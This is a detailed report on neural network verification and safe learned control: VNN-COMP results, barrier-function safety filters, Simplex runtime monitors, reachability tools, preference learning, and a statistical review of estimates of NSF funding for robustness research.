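Verification researchers have run a contest, VNN-COMP, every year since 2020 because claims about speed are hard to compare when each team picks its own networks. The 2025 contest had 8 teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 contest had 11 teams, 13 tools and 30 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The organizers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150.

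The main track had 3,373 questions. These were the five leading tools:

| Tool | Lead institution | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | Stony Brook University | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | CEA-List, France | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | George Mason University | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
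| NNV | Vanderbilt University | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |

The winner settled 94% of the questions. That figure slightly overstates the field's progress, because a deliberately simple tool entered by the organizers, which runs PGD and then tries CROWN without any splitting, settled 46%. The ACAS Xu questions have become easy. Three tools answered all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds each, including those on the property that Reluplex had failed to settle for four networks.

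Vibecheck is unusual because Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It came within 3% of the winning score and received no penalties.

Parameter counts are a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the contest was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of those properties let only a single pixel vary, which leaves most neurons in a fixed state. On a set of traffic sign classifiers with fewer than 2 million parameters, no tool proved any of the 45 properties, though α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them.

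Computing time still seriously limits the verification of networks that people would want to use. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, one of the organizers, trained six image classifiers to be easy to verify and ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries about them. About 5% were still unresolved after 1,000 seconds each. Widening one network raised the unresolved share from 7% to 14%. The wider network had a lower proved accuracy, 60% against 66%, but it might be the more robust of the two, since the unresolved queries could account for the whole difference.

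Training a network to be easy to verify also lowers its accuracy. Kaulen's best classifier was proved to label 35% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under any attack that changes each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255, the usual limit. It labeled only 57% of unaltered images correctly. The best defenses without proofs score about 75% under attack, but a new attack might reduce that figure.

Another way to address the amount of computation verification requires is quantitative verification, which aims to produce a figure like the 14% in the small example. Sampling can estimate such a figure for networks of any size, but without a sound guarantee. Most formal methods provide that guarantee but can't handle realistic networks. *The Case for Scalable Quantitative Neural Network Analysis* called for research to combine the two.

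### Disputed answers

When two tools in the contest disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply the input that causes it. The organizers check the claim by running the network on that input, but rounding can make the result ambiguous. Until 2026, they accepted inputs that broke the stated limits by a tiny amount, so a proof and a counterexample for the same question could both count as correct. They now require the input to satisfy the limits exactly. If the output misses the claimed violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the result can't be used to penalize another tool's proof.

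Penalties cover both false proofs and counterexamples that fail the check, so not all of them indicate unsoundness. Agate, an early prototype, received 955 penalties, and its developer attributed its poor result partly to a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on one set of language problems, where it earned 9,630 points for 963 correct answers but lost 12,900 to penalties.

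A false proof can escape notice if nobody finds a counterexample. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, received full marks after reporting proofs for all 200 questions about two small vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. (A transformer is the type of network behind today's language models.) The problem set's designers had removed the images on which the PGD attack could find an adversarial example, and warned that the set might therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but it also received ten penalties elsewhere and settled only a quarter of the questions about larger image classifiers. Its 200 proofs need an independent check before anyone relies on them.

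Two problem sets address this weakness. One contains counterexamples hidden where ordinary attacks are unlikely to find them, and α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on that set. The other turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their NP-completeness proof. The organizers eventually want every tool to supply certificates for its proofs. Ladner and colleagues also included tools whose positive answers are not strictly proofs. NNV, for example, can fall back on a statistical method for large networks, so some of the proofs counted in its total may hold only with high probability.

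### Writing down the right property

A verification result is only as useful as the property being checked. ACAS Xu had unusually good properties because the engineers who designed the system could say what advice was wrong in which situation. Even so, one of the ten properties in the Reluplex tests turned out to be a mistake. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues later learned that these were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice. A violation of a different property revealed a real discrepancy with the lookup table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining. The verifier's output looked the same in both cases, so people who knew the system had to determine which violations were errors.

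The problem is worse for an image classifier, because nobody can define by formula which arrays of pixels show a stop sign. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues explained in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) that researchers usually verify networks only in small regions around known images. Those regions leave out most of the images a camera will record, such as a stop sign from an angle that nobody photographed, so a network can be provably robust around every test image and still fail on the road.

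Some of the difficulty comes from the file formats. Most verifiers read properties in a format called VNN-LIB, whose original version could refer to only one network at a time, so nobody could state directly that a compressed network agrees with the original. It also had no loops or reusable definitions, so a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics took a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB for a single small image, and a mistake in them would be easy to miss. The file format for the networks themselves also had gaps. Its documentation defined one of the most common operations in image classifiers with a single vague sentence.

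Cordeiro and colleagues described two languages that let people write properties at a higher level. CAISAR translates one statement for many verifiers. Vehicle works with fewer verifiers, but it checks that the sizes of images and outputs match before verification starts, and it can pass a proved property on to a larger proof about the system around the network. In 2026 the contest introduced VNN-LIB 2.0, which has a formal grammar and allows several networks in one property. These tools make it easier to state a property correctly once somebody knows what it should be, but they can't define concepts the property may depend on, such as what a stop sign is.

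### NSF's part in the work

NSF's support is clearest in the later stages. NSF lists *Marabou 2.0* among the papers from award 2211505, without naming the funding program. The same award supported new bounds for softmax, an operation that transformers use throughout, and a theoretical result about networks whose neurons have smooth curves instead of the ReLU's sharp corner. Determining whether any algorithm could always verify such networks is equivalent to solving a problem that the logician Alfred Tarski posed decades earlier, which was still open when the researchers wrote.

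The paper on quantitative analysis credits award 2124039. The grant's title is similar and the award number dates from fiscal 2021, so this is almost certainly Bultan and Ding's FMitF grant. This credit is the strongest link between FMitF and a specific publication on verifying neural networks.

Ladner and colleagues credited five NSF awards in their account of the 2026 contest: 2107035, 2220401, 2220418, 2220426 and 2238133. Judging by their numbers, all five proposals date from fiscal 2021 or 2022, before NSF's first dedicated AI safety call. The Air Force, the US defense research agency DARPA and the German Research Foundation also contributed, and the companies SafeIntelligence and MathWorks paid for the computing.

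Three of the four leading tools came from teams whose senior member holds an NSF CAREER award related to verifying AI: Huan Zhang (α,β-CROWN), Bak (Vibecheck) and ThanhVu Nguyen (NeuralSAT). The first paper on NeuralSAT appeared in the year Nguyen's award began, so the grant may well have supported the tool from early on. CROWN is about seven years older than Zhang's award, so the award cannot have paid for it, but CROWN probably helped Zhang win the award.

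### How far the proofs reach toward large models

The contest includes modern network types, but usually in reduced form. Its two vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Their designers used fewer layers and replaced one standard component to make verification feasible. The object detector in another problem set has a much smaller core than the original.

One set of problems concerns chatbots. Its designers reworded questions such as whether the user is talking to a machine, then used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. They asked whether a small classifier would correctly label every point in a box around those lists. The two best tools settled all 1,080 problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. The proofs cover only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the language model that produced the numbers. Many points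 in each box may not correspond to any sentence.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyzed a complete language model, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It examined whether small changes to the numbers inside the model could change its choice of the next token, a word or piece of a word, from 50,257 possibilities. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified that the choice would stay the same in 40% of the 50 samples. The method relies on an approximation, so its certificates are not proofs in the sense of Reluplex. The researchers doubled the estimated error as a safety margin. Multiplying it by 1.5 had certified 54% of the samples, but some of those certificates were wrong. With the doubled margin, they found no errors in 450 checks across GPT-2 and a smaller model.

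Today's leading language models are far larger than GPT-2, and they write thousands of tokens, while this test covered only one. A developer would also want to prove properties that are harder to express, such as that a model never helps a user build a weapon. Nobody has defined that property as a set of permitted outputs that a verifier could check.

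## Proofs and trials of control with learned components

Suppose a verifier proves that a drone's neural network always outputs a climb rate within 0.1 meters per second of the intended one. This alone does not show that the drone is safe, because each output changes the inputs that follow. If the intended climb rate each second is half the remaining height error, the drone settles within 0.2 meters of its target. If the network's only input is vertical speed, nothing corrects the height, and the drone can drift 6 meters off in a minute under the same proven bound.

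Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) explained in *Verisig* that most verifiers rely on a ReLU network being made of linear pieces, while the equations for a moving vehicle are usually nonlinear. A tool like Reluplex therefore can't simply analyze the vehicle along with the network. CPS-funded researchers tried both to prove the whole control loop safe in advance and to override the learned component whenever it was about to cause harm.

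### Limiting the approach to danger

A control barrier function, h, measures how much room a system has before it reaches a safety limit. It is positive inside the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The system stays safe if h never falls too fast:

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number that the designer picks. The less room is left, the more slowly the system may use it up.

Take a cart that must stay at positions x below 10 meters, with its velocity u as the command. Let h = 10 − x. Then h falls at the rate u, and with α = 0.5 the rule becomes

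u ≤ 0.5(10 − x).

At x = 8, the cart may move forward at up to 1 meter per second. If a learned policy outputs a speed of 3, a filter between the policy and the motor reduces it to 1. The filter doesn't change a command of 0.4 or any command to back up. Starting from x = 8, a cart that always moves forward at the maximum allowed speed reaches 9.26 after two seconds and 9.99 after ten, but it never reaches 10.

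For a system with several commands, such as steering and braking, the filter solves a small optimization problem many times a second:

minimize |u − u_learned|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The filter picks the safe command closest to the learned policy's output. It needs a model of the vehicle but no information about the policy, which could be a neural network of any size.

The idea is much older than neural network controllers. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces it to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. Nagumo's condition restricts motion only at the limit itself, so under it alone the cart could arrive at 9.99 at full speed. Some later versions never let h fall, which would stop the cart from moving forward even at x = 0. The modern rule avoids both problems. It also brings the cart back if noise pushes it past the limit, since at x = 10.4 it requires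 a velocity of −0.2 or less.

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed this version with CPS support and simulated it on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, using controllers that were not learned. For cruise control, they made the distance to the car ahead a hard constraint and the driver's desired speed a soft one, so the controller gave up speed whenever the two conflicted. The simulation let the car ahead vary its speed and limited the force available to the car behind.

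Limits on force make the method harder to use than the cart example suggests. Suppose the command sets the cart's acceleration, the cart can brake at no more than 1 meter per second squared, and it is at x = 8 and moving at 3 meters per second. It needs 4.5 meters to stop, so it will reach 12.5 whatever the filter does. The designer has to subtract the stopping distance from the remaining room, for example with h = 10 − x − v²/2, which limits the speed at x = 8 to 2 meters per second. For an aircraft or a walking robot, finding a suitable h is often the hardest part of the work. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) derived tests that show where a filter will always have a safe command, but the tests apply only to linear systems.

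A filter can also keep a system safe but stop it from reaching its goal. If a robot's goal lies directly behind a pillar, its policy may keep commanding forward motion while the filter keeps reducing the speed, until the robot stops in front of the pillar. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) describes how a filter can create these unwanted stopping points even when the original controller would always reach the goal. Some of them are stable, so a small push does not free the robot.

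### Computing every state the loop can enter

Reachability analysis starts from a set of possible initial states and computes every state the system could enter later. If none of those states is unsafe, the system is safe. Tools usually compute a set somewhat larger than the true one, which keeps the proof sound but can raise false alarms.

The cart shows why a tool can't just combine separate results about the network and the vehicle, but has to keep track of which position led to which command. Suppose the policy commands 0.5(10 − x) once a second and the cart starts between 7.9 and 8.1. A network verifier would correctly report commands between 0.95 and 1.05. Adding the two ranges puts the next position between 8.85 and 9.15, so the range grows from 0.2 meters to 0.3. The true range shrinks to 0.1 meters, because a cart that starts farther back gets a larger command. After ten steps, the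 combined range is about 11.5 meters wide, while the true range is about a fifth of a millimeter.

Verisig does this by turning the network into another physical system. It handles networks built from the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a smooth curve that older networks used where newer ones have ReLUs. For a fixed z, the function g(t) = σ(tz) satisfies

dg/dt = z g(1 − g), with g(0) = 0.5 and g(1) = σ(z).

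A neuron's output is therefore the state that a simple dynamical system reaches after one unit of time. The same type of equation then describes both the car and the network, so Flow*, an existing tool for physical systems, can analyze them together.

Ivanov and colleagues tried this on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must first back up the opposite slope. The controller had two layers of 16 neurons. Researchers usually count the exercise as solved if the car averages at least 90 over 100 attempts, with 100 points for reaching the top and deductions for using the engine. Ivanov's team instead used Verisig to try to prove a score of at least 90 from every starting position. They divided the starting positions into 13 intervals and succeeded for 12, which took about three hours. In the last interval they found a start from which the car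 reached the top but used too much power and scored 88. An average over random starts could easily hide this flaw.

The second test used a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that followed a planned path past obstacles. Verisig proved that the drone would stay within 0.32 meters of the path, close enough to miss every obstacle. The proof took about seven and a half hours and covered starting positions in a square 10 centimeters wide.

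Other tools alternate between the network and the vehicle, computing the possible commands and then the states those commands could lead to. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (2018) took this approach some months before Verisig, and both papers described themselves as the first to verify such a loop. Sherlock, another early tool, computes the range of a ReLU network's outputs by combining a quick local search with an exact solver. According to Johnson's *Neural Network Verification in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* (2024), the Vanderbilt verifier NNV also alternates, for a number of control steps chosen in advance. A proof for 50 steps covers the 51st only if the vehicle has by then returned to a set of states that the proof already covers.

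The size of these problems is still a serious limit. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines the usual forward calculation with a backward one, which starts from a set of target states and computes which earlier states lead to it. If the two calculations meet, neither has to cover the whole path from the initial states to the targets. Combining them improved performance, but the paper calls even the forward calculation for nonlinear systems "quite challenging".

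### A drone that learned to fly without crashing

Reachability can also protect a system while it is still learning. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) treats the calculation as a game between the controller and the worst possible disturbance within fixed bounds. The safe set contains every state from which the controller can keep the system safe against any such disturbance. The learning algorithm can use any command inside this set, but a precomputed safe command takes over when the system reaches the edge.

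The researchers tested this on real quadrotors indoors. They set all of the learning algorithm's weights to zero and started it with the drone in midair, so its first action was to let the drone fall. The safety controller applied full thrust and stopped the drone just above the floor. The drone never crashed, but the safety controller had to step in repeatedly at first, which slowed the learning because the algorithm learned little while another controller was flying. After about 40 seconds the learned controller could make the drone climb, and after 60 seconds the drone roughly followed a path that alternated between 1.5 meters and 0.1 meters above the floor.

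The experiment's calculation had only two variables, height and vertical speed, because a motion capture system gave the drone its exact position and a separate controller handled sideways movement. With 100 grid points for each variable, that requires 10,000 points. A full model of a quadrotor usually has twelve variables, which would require 10²⁴. Fisac and colleagues acknowledged this scaling problem and pointed to newer methods that split a large system into loosely connected parts.

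### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture avoids analyzing the learned controller. It pairs an unverified, high-performance controller with a simple, verified backup, and a monitor decides which of the two is in control. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The monitor has to switch early enough for the backup to succeed. For example, a backup that brakes can't prevent a crash if it takes over at full speed a meter from a wall.

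In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) simulated a small rover that drove among obstacles at up to 0.8 meters per second. Its backup braked at 1.6 meters per second squared, so stopping from full speed took 0.2 meters. The researchers added a 0.2-meter margin and another centimeter for obstacles between two sensors' lines of sight. At full speed, the backup therefore had to take over before the nearest obstacle came within 0.41 meters. Every tenth of a second, the monitor simulated the network's next command and switched to the backup if the command would break this rule.

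In the original Simplex design, once the backup took over, it stayed in control. Phan and colleagues retrained the network while the backup was driving, then handed control back to the network. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs. The researchers then tested the network without the backup from 1,000 starting points. It proposed an unrecoverable command in 100 of these runs before retraining and 8 afterward, and it reached its target in 865 before and 970 afterward. About 71,000 retraining updates helped more than another three million steps of the original training.

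They also simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The backup can only turn off the pump, because nothing can remove insulin from the body after an overdose. They deliberately used a poorly trained network, which reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs. After 61 updates, it did not reach one in any of the runs.

A safety filter can prevent every accident during training and still leave a controller that depends on the filter completely. On a simulated pendulum, the researchers compared two ways of handling unsafe commands during training. In one, the backup replaced each unsafe command and the network learned only from the replacement. In the other, the network received a large penalty for the command it had proposed. The networks that had learned only from safe commands proposed unrecoverable ones in all 1,000 test runs, while the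 penalized networks never did.

Simplex needs a trustworthy backup controller, which may be hard to build for a complicated task. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues used checks while the system was running instead of proving the backup safe in advance, so even the backup could be a neural network. In simulations, the checks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, although the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

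The design can also protect against attackers. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) combined a neural controller with barrier functions on a simulated microgrid, a small local power network. The safety properties held even when the researchers tampered with the controller's inputs, because the monitor checked each command's effect on the grid, whatever had prompted it. This result does not cover attackers who can also corrupt the monitor's measurements.

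The idea persists in work on much newer AI systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes controllers built partly on large general-purpose models, with a Simplex monitor between the controller and the machine. The learned part can output any command, but it controls the machine only as long as the monitor allows.

### Fourteen tests on an F-16

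In September 2024, researchers and the US Air Force Test Pilot School tried a barrier-function filter on a modified F-16 fighter. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) say they believe this was the first use of the method on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. Their system constantly predicts what would happen if the plane began a level 180-degree turn. While the turn would keep the plane well within every limit, the pilot's commands pass through unchanged. As the margin shrinks, the system gradually blends in the commands for the turn.

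The team flew 14 test scenarios in five flights, with a human pilot who tried to break the limits. In one, the plane had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through the ceiling and then the floor. In another, the pilot tried to cross a boundary in the air several times within ten minutes. The plane stayed inside the altitude and boundary limits every time, but it exceeded the acceleration limit by fractions of a g. The filter's commands were within that limit, but the aircraft's actuators didn't respond exactly as the model predicted.

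The filter works the same way whatever issues the commands, so the result is encouraging for learned controllers too. The aircraft can fly under an AI pilot but didn't in these tests. A learned controller may issue faster or stranger sequences of commands than a person would, and fourteen scenarios are few for a system that would have to work for thousands of hours. The Air Force, not NSF, funded this work.

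### Cameras and the search for failures

The controllers in the proofs so far received clean numerical data. Verisig's car had its exact position and speed, the quadrotor had motion capture, and Phan and colleagues assumed that the controllers knew the rover's full state. A camera-guided car on a road receives images instead, and proving that it is safe would require specifying which images the camera could record from each position, in every kind of weather and light. In 2021, the survey *Neural Network Verification in Control* listed realistic cameras and laser sensors among the main open problems. Three years later, Johnson still described the surroundings as difficult to specify. The Vanderbilt group had worked on sonar images from an underwater vehicle, but it studied whether a network labels the images robustly, which is only one part of the control loop.

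Simulation offers weaker evidence than proof, but about much more realistic systems. *Scenic* (Fremont and Yue, 2018) introduced a programming language for describing scenes. A Scenic program states what must be true, such as cars being on the road, and gives probabilities for the rest, such as the gaps between cars. About 20 lines describe bumper-to-bumper traffic, and each run produces a different traffic jam. A network trained on such scenes detected cars better than networks trained on artificial images made with the leading methods.

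VerifAI, from the same Berkeley group, searches these scenarios for failures. The tool picks a scene, simulates the system, measures how close the system came to breaking a formal requirement, and uses the results to choose the next scene (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, *VERIFAI*, 2019). It records each violation so that engineers can look for a common cause and produce more training data like it.

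The most thorough trial concerned TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a runway. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) connected VerifAI to the flight simulator X-Plane, which drew the camera images and calculated the aircraft's motion. The trial therefore ran the whole loop, from image to steering to the next image, which none of the proofs had covered for a camera. The search found various failures, including cases in which the plane left the runway. The researchers diagnosed the causes and used the findings to retrain the network.

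A failure in X-Plane might not occur on a real runway. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) extended the method from simulation to real-world tests. Engineers can also add a monitor to a camera-based system. Singletary and colleagues cited neural network taxiing as one task where runtime assurance has succeeded. But a monitor that uses the same camera as the controller may be wrong at the same time.

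### When the model is wrong

All the guarantees depend on a model of the vehicle and its surroundings, and critics can fairly object that accidents tend to happen where the model is wrong. In the cart example, suppose a tailwind adds 0.3 meters per second that the designer didn't expect. The filter still allows commands up to 0.5(10 − x), so the cart settles at 10.6, past the limit. Subtracting 0.3 from every allowed command prevents this only for winds that add up to 0.3. Allowing for stronger winds reduces performance. With an allowance of 2, the cart could no longer move forward under its own power beyond x = 6, even without wind.

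Fisac and colleagues called this dependence a fundamental limitation of any safety analysis that uses a model. They had the drone check the model in flight by comparing its measured acceleration with the model's prediction and estimating the probability that the true disturbance lay within the assumed bounds. If the probability fell below a threshold, the safety controller took over, even when the drone was safe according to the original analysis.

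They tested this by switching on a fan near the floor about 45 seconds into a flight. The model did not account for the fan. Without the check, the drone hit the ground repeatedly, even though the researchers had designed its safety controller for large disturbances. With the check, the drone detected the discrepancy as it descended, retreated and stayed out of the affected region for the rest of the flight.

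In another flight, the check corrected an error made by the researchers' own method. The drone had recalculated its safe set from only ten seconds of data, and the new set was too large. Its measurements soon approached the edge of the new bounds, so the safety controller kept the drone away from the floor until more data produced a better estimate.

This is good evidence that a machine can detect some wrong assumptions in time. But the fan was a favorable case because its effect grew gradually as the drone came closer, whereas a broken rotor gives no such warning. The faster version of the check, used in the experiments, guarantees safety only locally, not for the whole flight.

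NSF is still funding work on the problem through Ivan Ruchkin's CAREER project at the University of Florida, *Rigorous Assumption Engineering for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (award 2440920, June 2025 to May 2030). Ruchkin argues that engineers struggle even to state the assumptions behind a system that learned from large amounts of complex data. The project aims first to discover those assumptions, because the ones nobody has thought of are the hardest case. It then aims to test them before and during operation, and to help the system recover when one fails. Its test cases are small racing cars, underwater vehicles and simulated street traffic.

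### Learning the goal from comparisons

The car that crawls along the highway would pass all of these safety checks, because its goal is wrong. Dorsa Sadigh, Anca Dragan, Shankar Sastry and Sanjit Seshia worked on this problem in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), in which a robot learns what a person wants by asking them to choose between two possible behaviors.

The follow-up, *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), explains that the method assumes a person's preferences follow a score for each trajectory, and it learns the weights in that score. Suppose the score for a drive is its progress minus an unknown weight c times its closeness to other cars. A fast drive has progress 10 and closeness 4, and a moderate one has 6 and 1. If the passenger prefers the moderate drive, then 6 − c > 10 − 4c, so c is more than 4/3. If the passenger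 also prefers it to a crawling drive with progress 1 and closeness 0, then 6 − c > 1, so c is less than 5 and the score favors neither reckless driving nor crawling.

"Active" means choosing questions that narrow the range quickly. The person has to wait while the computer finds the best next question, so the method in the 2018 paper generates questions in batches. People also answer inconsistently, particularly when two drives are nearly equal. No choice of c can represent a concern that the score leaves out, such as comfort.

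This is much closer to later alignment research than the rest of the work on control is. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), another follow-up, cites the paper alongside *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, also from 2017, which used neural networks to learn goals from comparisons. AI companies later used that approach to train chatbots.

### The awards behind the control work

| Work | Tested on | Main assumption | NSF awards credited |
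|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier functions, 2016 | Simulated cars | Accurate model and limits on force | CPS: 1239055, 1239037, 1239085 |
| Safe learning framework, 2017 | Real quadrotors | Bounded model error, exact position known | CPS: 0931843, 1239166 |
| Verisig, 2018 | Simulated car and quadrotor | Accurate model, known range of starting states | 1837244, no program named |
| Neural Simplex, 2019 | Simulated rover, pancreas and pendulum | Full state known, reliable backup | CPS: 1446832, and four awards without a CPS label |
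| F-16 filter, 2026 | Real aircraft | Simplified model of the aircraft | None |

The quadrotor work has the clearest link to the CPS program. Its acknowledgments list award 0931843 as well as FORCES. The award number dates the proposal to fiscal 2009, the year of the first CPS competition. The CPS program therefore funded research on safe learning through an award that predates the program's references to machine learning.

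The three awards for barrier functions are very probably parts of Grizzle's project on correct-by-design control software, since Grizzle was a co-author and the numbers fit. That project helped produce one of the most widely used ways to keep a learned controller within safe limits, although a strict count of machine learning awards leaves it out.

It is harder to tell which grants funded Scenic, VerifAI and the paper on preferences. Their subjects and dates fit VeHICaL, and its leader, Seshia, worked on both VerifAI and the preference paper, but a shared researcher does not establish which grant funded the work. A count of CPS results should therefore include each of these papers only if its acknowledgments name a CPS award.

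## Estimates from samples of NSF grants

A random sample of grants can show what share of NSF's AI money went to robust machine learning, which a list of known awards can't do because large awards are easier to find than small ones. *Trust Issues*, published in 2023 by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy group in Washington, used a random sample to estimate that about 6% of the money CISE spent on AI research in fiscal years 2018 to 2022 went mainly to robustness and safety. That money came through other programs, since it predates NSF's dedicated safety call. The estimate is rough because it is probably based on around 20 grants.

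### How FAS chose and sorted the grants

The researchers searched NSF's online award database for CISE grants that mentioned artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, natural language processing, reinforcement learning or their common abbreviations. The search returned about 1,000 grants for each fiscal year. Many had little to do with AI, because the researchers kept the search broad and planned to discard irrelevant grants by hand. They gave every grant a random number and kept the 100 with the lowest numbers in each year, which left 500 of about 5,000 grants.

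They then read each title and abstract and assigned the grant a main research direction, with a second or third if it seemed to have several aims. They counted four directions as "trustworthy AI": robustness and safety, interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its answers), fairness, and privacy. They divided the rest of AI research into "capabilities", which meant making AI systems better at their tasks, and "application", which meant using existing methods in another field, such as climatology. They labeled grants that weren't about AI "other" and excluded them from the calculation.

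Robustness and safety was usually the best-funded of the four trustworthy AI directions. Interpretability and fairness each received about 2% of the money. The four together received roughly 10% to 15% a year, or about 18% over the whole period if grants partly focused on trustworthy AI are included. The researchers saw no trend in the total or in robustness funding.

Privacy was the exception. FAS gives the rise in its share as 0.1% to about 5% in the study's summary, but as under 1% to over 6% in the body. Either rise is hard to reconcile with a flat total. The other three directions add up to about 10%, so if they had held steady, the total should have risen from about 10% to 15% or 16%. Perhaps the others fell slightly, or the yearly figures varied too much for the rise to be visible.

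The researchers dated the growth in privacy funding to around fiscal 2020 and could not explain it. Fiscal 2020 was the first year of awards under the SaTC solicitation that mentioned privacy attacks on models, so the new wording may have contributed. But the same paragraph of the solicitation mentioned robustness, and funding for robustness did not grow in the sample.

### How much could be chance

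The sampling error depends on how many of the 500 grants were about AI, which FAS did not report, but a separate count allows a rough estimate. *Spurring Science* (Schoeberl and Dohmen 2023), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found about 8,800 NSF grants for AI between January 2017 and May 2023, or about 1,400 a year. CISE spends about half of NSF's AI money. If it also makes half the AI grants, that is roughly 700 a year, or 70% of the grants a typical FAS search returned. The two groups defined AI differently, so 300 AI grants out of 500 is a reasonable and slightly cautious assumption.

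For a share p in a random sample of n grants, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.06 and n = 300, the margin is 2.7 percentage points, so the true share could easily be as low as 3.3% or as high as 8.7%. If the sample is a tenth of the full list, the margin is slightly smaller, about 2.5 points.

The estimate for a single year is much less certain. With 60 AI grants, the margin is about 6 points, as large as the share itself. The formula is also unreliable for such small numbers, since 6% of 60 is fewer than four grants. An exact calculation for four grants out of 60 gives a range from about 2% to 16%.

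Finding no trend in robustness is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed. Suppose the true share doubled from 4% in 2018 to 8% in 2022. On average, the sample would contain 2.4 robustness grants from 2018 and 4.8 from 2022, and chance alone often produces a difference that large. The researchers would have needed about 550 AI grants from each of those two years, which is most of the AI grants on the list, to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling.

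The growth in privacy funding calls for the same caution. A 0.1% share of the money in 2018 can't represent more than one or two very small grants. For example, the sample might have had no privacy grants among 60 in 2018 and four among 60 in 2022. Even if the true share hadn't changed, all four would fall in the same year about 12% of the time. The evidence is stronger if the share was also high in 2020 and 2021, as the researchers' dating suggests.

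These calculations treat grants as equal in size, but FAS was estimating shares of money. Unequal sizes make the estimate less precise because a few large grants can dominate the total. Statisticians often correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + c², where c is the standard deviation of the grant sizes divided by their average. If c is 1, which is plausible for a mix of workshops, ordinary projects and large centers, 300 grants give only as much precision as 150 equal-sized ones. The margin of error then grows to 3.8 percentage points for the 6% figure and 8.5 for a single year.

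One large award could more than double a year's estimated robustness share. The lead award for the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning was $2,954,421. Suppose the other 60 AI grants sampled in a year averaged $500,000 and 6% of their money went to robustness. Adding the center's award would raise the robustness share to 14%. Any given award had about one chance in ten of entering the sample, so whether this happened depended on chance. NSF expected each National AI Research Institute to receive up to $20 million over five years, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of its fiscal 2023 budget request. If a single $20 million award were added to the same 60 grants, it would make up 40% of the year's sampled money.

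### What the search and the abstracts leave out

The search terms did not include "neural network", "deep learning", "adversarial" or "autonomous". The FMitF grant for "Scalable and Quantitative Verification for Neural Network Analysis and Design" has none of the search terms in its title, so the search would find it only if one appeared elsewhere in its record. Most abstracts on neural networks probably mention machine learning, so the search may have missed only a few such grants.

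Control research is more likely to be missing. A project like Grizzle's, whose control software had no learned component, would probably not match the search terms. The researchers also searched only CISE grants, so they missed all CPS grants that the Directorate for Engineering managed.

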